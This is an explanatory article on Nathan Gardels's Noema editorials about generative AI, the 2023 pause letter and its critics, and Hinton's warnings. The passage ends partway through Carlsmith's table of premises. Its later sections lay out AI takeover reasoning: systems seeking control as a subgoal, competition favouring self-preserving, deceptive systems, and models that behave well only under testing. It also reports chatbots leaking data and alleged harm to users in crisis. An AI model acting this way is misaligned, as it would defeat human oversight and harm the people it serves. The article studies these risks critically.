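# Nathan Gardels's Noema editorials on generative AI and the 2023 pause debate

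## Gardels, Noema and the call for a pause in March 2023

Nathan Gardels (born 1952) is an American journalist and the editor-in-chief of Noema, a magazine of long essays and interviews about technology, politics and philosophy. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he has written often about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content after learning patterns from very large collections of examples. He studied political theory and urban planning and has been an editor for four decades, but he is not a computer scientist.

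Gardels ran New Perspectives Quarterly, a journal of social and political thought, from its founding in 1985 until 2014. From 1989 he also edited Global Viewpoint and Nobel Laureates Plus, two services of the Los Angeles Times syndicate that had 35 million readers in 15 languages, according to the Berggruen Institute's profile *Nathan Gardels*. He and the investor Nicolas Berggruen founded the Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, in 2010, after gathering scholars, business leaders and politicians to discuss the financial crisis, failing political institutions and the rise of China, according to its staff in *An institute exploring the ideas we need for our changing world*. In 2014 the Institute started an online publication, The WorldPost, with Gardels as editor-in-chief. It partnered first with HuffPost and then, from 2018, with The Washington Post. The Institute began publishing its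 own magazine with *Noema I* (2020).

Noema disclaims any particular national, economic or partisan interest on its website, but it is close to the AI industry, and Gardels considers this a strength. In *Noema Celebrates Its Fifth Anniversary*, Gardels (2025) wrote that a "wide network of relationships in Silicon Valley" lets the magazine discuss AI with the people who build it. Some of those people write for Noema, and at least one has sat on the Institute's board.

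### The editor's note

Most weeks Gardels publishes an editor's note, a short signed essay that he often builds around the magazine's other articles. His Noema author page, *Nathan Gardels*, lists fifteen pieces for the fifteen weeks between 24 July and 6 November 2026.

Gardels wrote *The AI We Empower Will Demand More From Us* when GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to the first ChatGPT model, was new. About two thirds of the piece is quotation. He quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's top AI scientist, and LeCun's colleague Jacob Browning on why chatbots talk without caring about anybody. He also quoted the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, whom he identified as a Berggruen Institute board member, on keeping human judgment at the center. The longest quotation came from GPT-4. Hoffman had given it the reflections of Henry David Thoreau and asked what people would gain and lose in a world that AI dominates.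 Gardels wrote the introduction, the connecting phrases and a closing sentence about the need for vigilant human guidance.

In a sentence reporting LeCun and Browning's conclusion, Gardels uses the phrase "these nihilistic machines" outside the quotation marks. The note doesn't make clear whether "nihilistic" is his judgment or theirs.

So the best evidence of Gardels's opinions in a note like this one is the few sentences he writes in his own voice. His choice of whom to quote is weaker evidence. It shows whom he thought worth hearing that week, and an editor has reasons other than agreement to praise his own magazine's essays. Because he writes weekly, he can also present a sceptic in one note and an alarmed scientist in another without reconciling their views. A claim he repeats in his own voice over months is much better evidence of what he thinks.

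### From ChatGPT to the pause letter

Boston Review (2024) dated the rise of generative AI from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI made ChatGPT widely available. The program runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns by predicting text. Developers split a very large body of text into short fragments, give the network a sequence of them, and have it compute a probability for every possible next fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the network's billions of numerical weights so that the actual next fragment becomes slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the network can generate text by repeatedly choosing a likely fragment and adding it to the sequence. Further training on human ratings makes the output more useful for answering questions. Because nobody writes the resulting behavior down as rules, developers can test what a model does far more easily than they can explain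 it.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By then Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and Google was bringing out a rival, Bard. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, responded with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which soon became known as the pause letter. It is dated 22 March but came out about a week later. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* reported over 1,100 signatures by the night of 28 March, and the Institute counted 27,565 by 5 May.

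The signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to cover all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium." During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." Work on existing models could continue.

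The signatories' main reason was that labs were racing to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate even fulfilling jobs, or develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The last of these is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. They argued that such decisions should not be made by "unelected tech leaders". They also cited OpenAI in support of a pause. The company had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of computing power. The signatories wrote that this point had come.

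Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted that the letter did not define a model's power or explain how verification would work. Two days later, Future of Life Institute staff gave a partial answer in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). They wrote that most researchers consider the total computation in a training run a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some limit, which they did not specify.

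The Institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with, among others, Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The Institute's list of prominent signatories includes three DeepMind research scientists but no leaders of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the companies whose consent a voluntary pause most needed.

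### Why they signed

For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), checked whether the signatories all expected AI to kill everyone and thought a six-month pause would help. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions, some through written questionnaires, and spoke with 21 signatories.

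Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement from many tech leaders that AI was too important to leave to the market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, since a thousand signatures would change nothing by themselves. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for caution that would otherwise put them at a competitive disadvantage.

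A large majority did not expect the letter's apocalyptic scenario either. They worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, the concentration of power in a few firms, and models whose workings nobody could inspect. A few shared the existential concern. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humankind was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

This was a course paper with a small sample, as its authors acknowledge, and about three quarters of the people they contacted did not contribute. People with reservations may have been more willing to talk, so the paper can't be used to estimate what share of the 27,565 signatories held any given view. It does show that some well-informed people signed the pause letter while largely rejecting its text, so a signature is poor evidence that someone believed any particular sentence.

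### The objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about advanced AI for two decades, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. In an article for TIME on 29 March, he granted that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. But he feared superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best human abilities across nearly all intellectual tasks, and thought a lab might cross the critical line without noticing. He argued that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue, and so nobody knew how to make a superintelligence care about people. One that did not care would use the world in ways that left no room for its inhabitants. Engineers normally learn from failures, but he argued that the first serious failure here would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He thought the safety problem could easily take thirty years to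 solve and wrote, "We are not going to bridge that gap in six months."

Yudkowsky therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, a steadily lowered limit on the computing power anyone may use, tracking of every specialized chip sold, and a willingness to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Readers took the airstrike proposal as a call for violence. Yudkowsky replied that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force and that he preferred to state openly what enforcement would require. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

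If Yudkowsky was right about the first failure, the pause letter did not go nearly far enough. A writer for the libertarian magazine Reason took the opposite view, that human beings advance through trial and error and will do so with AI too. No experiment supported either premise in 2023, and much of the disagreement over the pause depends on which one a person finds more believable. At least one of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees, the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman, agreed with Yudkowsky on this point, though he worried mostly about nearer-term problems.

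Researchers who studied the harms of existing systems thought the letter focused on the wrong dangers. Its first citation was a 2021 paper known as *Stochastic Parrots*, and four of that paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, publicly objected. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". They argued in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause”* that the harms were already present and came from the acts of people and corporations.

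Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the most detailed version of this case in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They argued that disinformation is already easy to write but hard to distribute, and that the likelier harm comes from people trusting plausible output too much. The news site CNET, for example, used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. On jobs, they expected companies to gain power over workers, and pointed to artists whose work had been used in image generators without payment and to workers paid less than two dollars an hour to filter content. On safety, they noted that attackers could already trick chatbots into leaking confidential data. They argued that a pause on new training would fix none of these problems, because the models causing them were already on the market.

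That last point is correct. The Future of Life Institute replied that work on present and future harms can go on at the same time, which does not really answer it. The charge of hype has held up less well. Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the letter made AI systems look "much more powerful than they really are", but models have since gone far beyond GPT-4.

Critics also questioned whether a pause could work. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote on Twitter that only governments could enforce one, and that letting them halt technologies they do not understand would be "awful innovation policy", as Kahn reported. In April, Ng and LeCun argued against the pause in an online discussion that drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call for*. Commenting under a reprint of the letter on Daily Nous, a philosophy news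 site, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli worried that only conscientious developers would heed the appeal, allowing the others to get ahead.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued on technical grounds that knowledge of how to build language models was widespread, that the cost was falling fast, and that a compressed model in the same class as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 MacBook Air. This argument seems weaker than they intended, because the letter concerned only the training of models stronger than GPT-4. In 2023 that took a large data center and a great deal of money, whereas the laptop was only running an older model. The Future of Life Institute made much the same point when it described its target as "a very small pool of actors".

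The Institute's argument about timing was weaker. Its staff assured critics that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded on the same page that the safety and governance measures they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". So they hoped for political will more than finished protocols, which is close to what many of the signatories had told Struckman and Kupiec.

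No lab paused because of the letter. Reiner believed that companies had slowed down somewhat, but said it was impossible to know. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared before a Senate subcommittee alongside Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter. Commonweal reported that the two agreed the industry needed vigorous regulation, but that Altman resisted calls for a moratorium.

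## The editorials of 2023: GPT-4, the pause and the Oppenheimer comparison

Gardels wrote at least two editor's notes about generative AI in 2023. Noema's website gives no date for either, but their contents indicate roughly when he wrote them. In *The AI We Empower Will Demand More From Us*, he refers to a Noema essay of the same week, whose author mentions The Guardian's *The stupidity of AI* (2023), an article of 16 March. Gardels therefore finished the note on or after 16 March, possibly before the pause letter came out at the end of the month. He wrote the other note, about J. Robert Oppenheimer and the atomic bomb, after June, most likely in late July, since Christopher Nolan's film about Oppenheimer opened on 20 July, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can we become wisdom, the preserver of worlds?* (2023).

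### What chatbots lack

Gardels took the premise of the GPT-4 note from an essay Noema had published on 7 March, Browning and LeCun's *AI Chatbots Don’t Care About Your Social Norms* (2023). They begin by saying that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, could say the wrong thing in only one way, by giving a response that was statistically unlikely given the preceding words. With ChatGPT, human ratings also pushed the program toward what a person would judge appropriate. But people in conversation can be rude, dishonest, irrelevant or tactless in countless ways, and they mostly manage not to be.

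Browning and LeCun explain this through social norms. A norm differs from a convention in that people punish anyone who breaks it, whether by public shaming or by refusing a second date. Children learn to feel shame when someone catches them lying. Adults know that they can lose nearly everything if they get a bad reputation, so even selfish people watch what they say.

A chatbot has no reputation to defend. It follows norms loosely because it predicts how conversations usually go, but a slightly different prompt can produce conspiracy theories or racist tirades. These are also statistically plausible, since people post them on Reddit. A chatbot may also apologize for a correct answer if the user says it's wrong. Browning and LeCun conclude that chatbots work well in scripted situations with a lot of leeway, such as running a fantasy game or drafting advertising copy, but that people shouldn't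 trust them the way they trust one another.

Gardels quoted the passages about indifference at length but left out two points that complicate them. Browning and LeCun call chatbots "plenty smart" and warn readers against feeling smug. They also argue that programmers who fix bad responses will always lag behind the people trying to elicit them, because nobody can predict every way a chatbot could go wrong.

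The word "nihilistic" doesn't appear in Browning and LeCun's essay, so the phrase "these nihilistic machines" is Gardels's own. It is an odd description, because a nihilist believes that values are worthless, while Browning and LeCun describe programs with no attitude to anything, and they ask readers not to treat these programs as human.

Gardels also presented Browning and LeCun's argument as one about meaning, in which people and chatbots share words but not what the words mean. They do write that people and chatbots are "talking past each other", but most of their essay is about accountability, which is a separate problem because a program could know exactly what a promise is and still have no reason to keep one.

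### Cohn-Gordon's Narcissus

Gardels next brought in Reuben Cohn-Gordon, an AI researcher who once studied classics. He credited Cohn-Gordon with showing that the most advanced AI recognizes patterns but "utterly lacks contextual understanding", and praised his use of Ovid's Narcissus, who falls in love with his own reflection.

Cohn-Gordon, in *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind*, argued nearly the opposite. In his view, people who dismiss a chatbot as "mere pattern recognition" assume that intelligent behavior must have true understanding behind it, which the machine lacks. He traced this assumption to classical AI, whose researchers hoped to write down the rules of language and thought the way one writes a program. ChatGPT answers questions even though nobody built a grammar of English or a database of facts into it.

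Cohn-Gordon's reply draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who described a tourist who sees all the departments in Oxford and then asks where the university is. Ryle called this a category mistake, because the university consists of those departments. Cohn-Gordon argues that we make the same mistake when we watch a system behave intelligently and then ask where its understanding is. Narcissus therefore stands for the researcher, rather than the machine, because the researcher is looking for an essence that doesn't exist.

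Cohn-Gordon offered a few conversations as evidence. When two critics asked GPT-3 what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it said they eat toast and fruit. ChatGPT replied that fried eggs aren't alive and don't eat. He also asked ChatGPT to translate "I want to travel the world" into the language of the country whose capital is Madrid. It translated the sentence correctly into Spanish, then described two situations in which a speaker would say it for different reasons. He wrote that by Ryle's standard ChatGPT "genuinely does understand", though less skillfully than a person.

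So Gardels supported the claim that AI lacks understanding by citing an author who had just written an essay against the whole idea. Noema's subtitle accurately summarizes the essay's argument that researchers are "searching for the essence of intelligence when it doesn't exist".

A few exchanges could not settle the matter in 2023, but later evidence has strongly favored Cohn-Gordon on the questions that can be tested. Critics had predicted that purely statistical methods would soon reach their limits. By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove and finishing programming jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. Systems that can do this understand context in every sense that affects the work.

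Sceptics can still fall back on arguing about what kind of thing a model is. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in the journal Science, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argued that people should not see large models primarily as intelligent agents, and proposed comparing them with the information systems that transformed societies in the past. No test score could refute this view, since it isn't a prediction about what models will fail at. But it has become less natural as developers set models to work as agents, which plan and act over many steps toward a goal. Gardels also sounded less certain by then. He began his interview with the philosopher Tobias Rees for Noema's *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture* by saying that the nature of machine intelligence "remains unclear".

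Browning and LeCun's point about caring has held up better than Gardels's point about understanding, because becoming more skilled does not give a model friends to lose or a reputation to protect.

### Whether indifference is dangerous

People don't fear pocket calculators, even though calculators have no concern for anyone. Indifference removes a restraint on doing harm but doesn't create a motive for it, so how much it matters depends on the system's other properties and on the people using it.

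Browning and LeCun thought chatbots had no goals. On that view, the danger lies in relying on a program as if it cared, and they did warn of "real dangers". Some users have since trusted ChatGPT more than their friends or family, according to First Things' *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots*. In November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on a single day, three of them from people who said ChatGPT had provoked their mental health crises. These are allegations, but they concern the kind of harm to expect when a fluent program does not care what happens to the person it is talking to.

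Yudkowsky feared a capable system that does pursue goals. That would be a different and worse problem, because the system would be indifferent to whatever stood in its way. Gardels moved from one problem to the other in a single sentence, in which the absence of shared meanings leads "others" to worry that "our inorganic offspring" may become our masters. Nothing in Browning and LeCun supports that step, because what they called an "idle chatterbox" would not seek mastery.

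Gardels concluded that AI requires "the vigilant guidance of humans", who have a conscience and social sense that language models cannot supply. This is sensible if the machine is merely limited, since a person can judge what it drafts. It is a weak answer to the other two dangers, because a user in a mental health crisis may be in no state to guide anything, and a system with goals of its own might resist guidance. Browning and LeCun's remark about programmers who are always behind the curve, which Gardels left out, also counts against his conclusion. He did not say who should guide AI, or whether they should have the power to stop a model's release.

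### Hoffman's partner

Hoffman had approached guidance more practically, as a user. He wrote *Impromptu*, the book Gardels quoted, through hundreds of prompts to GPT-4, and described it on the website of his venture capital firm, Greylock, as a sort of travelog. In a talk recounted in the Computer History Museum's *Humanity + AI*, he called himself a techno-optimist rather than a techno-utopian. He thinks people have always evolved through their tools, from fire to the printing press, and that "homo techne" would be a better name for the species than Homo sapiens.

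In *Impromptu*, Hoffman urged people to treat GPT-4 and its successors as partners and never as replacements. He acknowledged the paradox that as the models improve and require less from their users, people "will need to demand more" from themselves. Gardels adapted this for his title, but there it is AI that demands more from us. Hoffman's version is more worrying, because the effort has to come from users just when the technology has stopped requiring it. Partnership can decay into dependence without anyone choosing it, and Hoffman offered little against this beyond urging people to insist on partnership.

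GPT-4's imitation of Thoreau describes what the decay might look like. The narrator lives among machines that have ended toil, disease and war and have made people "their pupils and their pets". People have become spectators without the machines seizing anything by force, and the narrator wants to give up the comforts and live deliberately. Gardels called it the most fascinating passage in the dialogues, just after quoting two authors who thought conversation with chatbots was pointless. The passage is a skilled pastiche whose last sentence comes almost word for word from *Walden*, so it is not evidence of what GPT-4 expected or wanted. But the people it describes have lost the vigilance that Gardels's conclusion depends on.

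Gardels told readers that Hoffman sat on the Berggruen Institute's board, but not that he was an early investor in OpenAI and a member of Microsoft's board. The introduction to On Being's *Reid Hoffman* mentions both. Microsoft was building OpenAI's technology into its products at the time. In *Impromptu*, Hoffman also gave a flattering account of OpenAI's purpose, which he said was to put AI directly into the hands of millions so that it might empower individuals instead of controlling them from above. Hoffman may still be right to recommend GPT-4 as a partner, but he had an interest in its success that Gardels's note did not disclose.

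His outlook suited the magazine. In *Noema V* (2024), the Berggruen Institute endorsed a reviewer's description of Noema's perspective as that of "dystopia-aware techno-optimists".

### Gardels and the pause letter

Searches of Noema found no 2023 editor's note in which Gardels explicitly mentions the pause letter. One may exist, since the list on his author page goes back only to July 2026.

Gardels could have discussed the pause letter in the Oppenheimer note, where he quoted at length from an essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin. Harari signed the letter. *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’* (Mollman, 2023) reported on the essay on 24 March, a few days before the letter became public. Gardels repeated the essay's advice to reckon with AI before politics and daily life come to depend on it. Many people agreed with that advice but still thought a six-month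 halt in training was a bad idea, so we can't tell from the quotation whether Gardels would have signed.

### The Oppenheimer comparison

Gardels's *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI* started from Nolan's remark that some AI scientists had told him they were having an "Oppenheimer moment", fearing what they had made. Gardels cast Sam Altman as the new Oppenheimer. He quoted Altman wondering whether releasing ChatGPT had been "something really bad", and telling a Senate hearing that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Altman had invited the comparison by likening the scale of his project to that of the American effort to build the bomb, according to Alta, which cited a New York Times profile.

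Altman also told the senators that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent this. Commonweal quoted that remark, but Gardels did not. With it included, the warning sounds less like remorse and more like an offer from a company that intended to continue its work.

Gardels then set two accounts of the danger side by side. Harari, Harris and Raskin feared for culture. They argued that people have always lived inside stories invented by other people, and that law, money and religion all consist of language. A machine that masters language can therefore manipulate all of them, until people live inside "the hallucinations of nonhuman intelligence" without knowing it. This is a serious worry, but the harm has little in common with that of a bomb, because its victims might never notice it.

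Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at the Quebec AI Institute had taken the opposing view in Noema, writing that extinction through a rogue AI was extremely unlikely. They worried more about surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and the loss of whole occupations. They argued that species die out because others compete with them for resources, hunt or over-consume them, or alter their climate or habitat, and that none of this applied to AI "as it stands". They added that AI depends on people much as people depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve humanity.

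The plant comparison is too weak for the argument, because people depend on plants and still clear forests. Machines would also depend on people only until they could run power stations and chip factories without human workers. Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues make a stronger argument that a rogue system would face many physical obstacles, which would give researchers several chances to step in.

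Gardels does not seem to have dismissed existential risk, since he ended his discussion of Altman by warning of something that would "bring existential risk ever closer". But the heading over this part of the note, "The 'Terminator' Scenario Is A Low Probability", reads as agreement with them.

Gardels's own argument concerned what he called the other Oppenheimer moment. In the 1950s the American government stripped Oppenheimer of his security clearance after he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and called for controlling nuclear weapons together with other nations, including adversaries. In June 2023 Altman told AI scientists in Beijing that governing advanced AI would need the best minds from around the world. Gardels feared that "McCarthy-like anti-China hysteria in Washington" would overwhelm this sense of universal responsibility, and that Chinese scientists who cooperated would run the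 same risk at home. He ranked the use of AI as a weapon in the conflict between the United States and China first among present dangers.

The comparison holds up well as a point about politics. Both cases involve a powerful technology, two rival states, and experts who come under suspicion when they propose talking to the other side. Each state also has reason to fear that restraint will only help its rival.

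The Oppenheimer comparison is much weaker as a comparison between Altman and Oppenheimer themselves. Gardels wrote that Oppenheimer's crime was opposing the hydrogen bomb's "deployment". In fact, Oppenheimer advised against a crash program to develop the bomb in the first place, in 1949, before any country had one. Altman resisted a moratorium on developing stronger models. The signatories of the pause letter were closer than Altman to Oppenheimer's position on whether to build the next, more powerful technology. Altman also ran a company with a product to sell, while Oppenheimer had worked for a wartime government.

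The technologies also differ in ways that matter for control. After the first test in 1945, nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do, but experts mentioned in Gardels's note disagree about whether AI could threaten humanity at all. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can count and guard, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. Training a frontier model does require many specialized chips in large data centers, which are probably AI's closest equivalent to fissile material.

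Gardels discussed none of this, and his proposals for governing AI were general. He welcomed a statement by the American secretaries of state and commerce, Antony Blinken and Gina Raimondo, that no country or company can shape AI's future alone. He objected, reasonably, that their initiatives included only the democratic world, and he wanted Washington and Beijing to deal with each other directly "to blunt an AI arms race". He did not say what the two governments should agree to limit or how either could check the other. Altman had at least cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model when he testified to Congress. Its inspectors verify that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

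Gardels asked responsible people on both sides to use "the wisdom that can't be imparted to machines". The last sentence of his GPT-4 note makes nearly the same claim. Because he made it twice in his own voice, months apart, it is the best evidence from 2023 of what he believed. But the two notes are somewhat at odds. In the first, he presents human judgment as the remedy for what machines lack, while in the second he sees the worst danger in human rivalry, which might turn AI into a weapon.

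Writers still make the Oppenheimer comparison. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an essay for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opens with the film's scene in which Oppenheimer tells President Truman that he has blood on his own hands. Truman mocks him and replies that people in Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. The scene illustrates Gardels's fear that governments will override the scientists.

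Sebastian Mallaby's history of AI gives the companies a larger role. According to RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026), Mallaby concludes that scientific, commercial, technological and political competition overrode both the warnings about safety and people's personal commitments to it. Gardels saw the political rivalry clearly in 2023 but wrote almost nothing about the commercial one, in which Altman was a leading competitor.

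## Hinton's warning as Gardels explained it

Geoffrey Hinton, the British-Canadian computer scientist whom journalists call the godfather of AI, left Google in the spring of 2023 and began warning that the technology he had helped create might take control away from people. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, but by June the three disagreed in public, as Lambert (2023) described in *A warning from the godfathers of AI*. Bengio shared Hinton's fears, while LeCun expected AI to do good.

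On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it. So did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. This statement was easier for them to sign because it didn't call for anyone to stop anything. It also gave no reasons and didn't explain how AI might cause extinction.

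In an editor's note of early 2024, Gardels complained that few of "those in the know" ever explain in lay terms what an existential threat from AI means or how it might come about. He thought Hinton had done so on 19 February in the Romanes Lecture, an annual public lecture at the University of Oxford. The note came out the following week and is almost entirely a summary of that lecture.

Gardels introduced Hinton dramatically, as a man whose "epiphany" had led him "to defect" from Google. Hinton gave a plainer account in an interview with the University of Edinburgh (2024), saying he left because he was old and used the occasion to warn people. But in May 2023, according to Cherwell's *“Godfather of AI” gives lecture on AI and its risks*, he told The New York Times that he regretted his part in how advanced AI had become.

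### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton's argument starts with hardware. A brain is analog, and its neurons have their own quirks. Learning adjusts the connections between those particular neurons, so the settings would be useless in another brain and are lost when the brain dies. Digital chips all follow instructions in the same way, so a trained network can run on any suitable machine. Hinton wrote that this "makes the model immortal" in the abstract of an earlier version of the talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). The word "immortal" is therefore his, and Gardels quoted it correctly.

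Hinton's abstract also mentions that digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, which Gardels left out. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while training a large model takes megawatts. Hinton spent his last years at Google looking for a way to train networks on cheap, low-power analog hardware, but nothing he tried worked as well at large scale as the standard digital method. Early in 2023, he began to suspect that the digital systems were better. Gardels dated this epiphany to the release of GPT-4, which makes it sound like a reaction to an impressive chatbot.

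The second step is that identical copies can share what they learn. Suppose a program estimates the price of a fruit order by multiplying the number of apples by one weight and the number of pears by another. Both weights start at 1, but an apple costs 3 and a pear 5. Two copies of the program process different orders. Copy A gets an order of one apple for 3 and calculates that the apple weight should rise by 2. Copy B gets an order of one pear for 5 and calculates that the pear weight should rise by 4. Each calculates no change for the fruit missing from its order. The program averages these changes, raising the apple weight by 1 and the pear weight by 2, so both copies now have the weights 2 and 3. A second round brings them to 2.5 and 4, and a third to 2.75 and 4.5. Copy A's pear weight is now close to the correct price, even though none of its orders included a pear.

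Developers do this with thousands of copies and billions of weights. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes an interview in which Hinton described copies that "change all their weights by the average of what everybody wants".

A teacher can't do the same for a pupil, whose neurons have different connections. The teacher has to put the knowledge into sentences, and the pupil has to practice until their answers are similar to the teacher's. This works well for the price of a pear but badly for reading X-rays, which a doctor learns over many years and can only partly put into words. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton put the advantage of digital copies in sharing knowledge at a factor of millions.

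Gardels concluded that machines are heading for what he called "virtual omniscience", which is more than the argument supports. Pooling only spreads knowledge that some copy has already acquired, along with any mistakes in the data. In the example, neither copy learned the price of a plum, because nobody had ordered one. Gardels also quoted Hinton's remarkable but far weaker claim that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

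A more serious objection is that knowing many facts is not the same as being intelligent. The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that people have an inborn capacity for language that machines lack, according to a Financial Times column on the lecture. Hinton replied that GPT-4 had learned language anyway and could reason, and he told his Oxford audience, "I am making a very strong claim that these models do understand". Evidence from later models supports Hinton on this point, as it supported Cohn-Gordon.

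Gardels didn't mention this part of the lecture. A year earlier he had told his readers that AI lacked contextual understanding, so he was now recommending a lecture that contradicted him. He may have changed his mind without saying so.

### Competition

In Gardels's summary, competing superintelligences will go through "a survival-of-the-fittest evolutionary culling", in which whichever system grabs the most resources becomes the smartest. Hinton did say something like this, but conditionally, while Gardels presented it as something that will happen. Hinton said in the lecture that if AI systems get into a competition with each other, "they'll start behaving like chimpanzees", and that if they acquire any notion of self-preservation, they may decide that they matter more than people. Lofthouse (2024), in *We Might Be Doomed, But It's Not a New Idea*, likewise reported that the danger arises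 "in the event that" superintelligences go up against each other.

He also left out a more comforting remark. According to the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024), Hinton said that digital intelligence is immortal and does not evolve, which should make it less prone to religion and war. This is consistent with the chimpanzee remark only if machines have not started to evolve but might.

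Natural selection requires systems that differ, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer copies as a result. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that commercial competition could create these conditions. In *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024), he reasons that competition rewards developers who reduce human control, since people are slow, expensive and unreliable. Systems that preserve themselves, deceive and seek power would then spread more widely than systems that don't.

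But people still choose which models to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed, and few customers want an assistant that grabs resources. This is a good objection as long as people can tell which models would do that, because they would also choose a model that behaves well only during testing.

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks raised another objection when criticizing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's earlier picture of superintelligence. Wilks (2019) found it "anti-evolutionary" to imagine machines that destroy one another and never cooperate or reproduce, and contrasted this with our cooperative home life. He was right that evolution also produces cooperation, but machines that cooperated with each other might not include us, just as human cooperation has done little for most other animals.

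### Control as a subgoal

The most important step doesn't require competition. A subgoal is a step toward another goal. An AI agent that plans a holiday has to arrange the journey and find a hotel, and users want it to work out these subgoals by itself. Hinton told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, "There's a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control." A system with a harmless goal could still seek money, computing power or freedom from interruption, because these would help it succeed.

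Gardels got this step wrong. He wrote that the most intelligent systems will reach for control "by seeking to ascertain the 'subgoals' of their programmed orientation", which makes finding subgoals a way to gain control. In Hinton's argument, control is itself the subgoal. The difference matters because Gardels had promised to explain how the threat might come about, and this step explains why a machine might seek power even if nobody designed it to be ambitious. In Gardels's version, the motive comes from self-preservation and rivalry instead, so a reader could reasonably conclude that a single AI with no rivals would be safe.

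Gardels then wrote that once superintelligence has "chain of thought reasoning" it will prompt itself and "set its own goals and orientation". In chain of thought reasoning, which developers were already using in 2022, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This helps the model choose how to pursue a goal, which is different from choosing new ultimate goals. Hinton's argument doesn't require a model to choose new ultimate goals.

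Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the argument much more carefully. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided it into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents that plan become feasible by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
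| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

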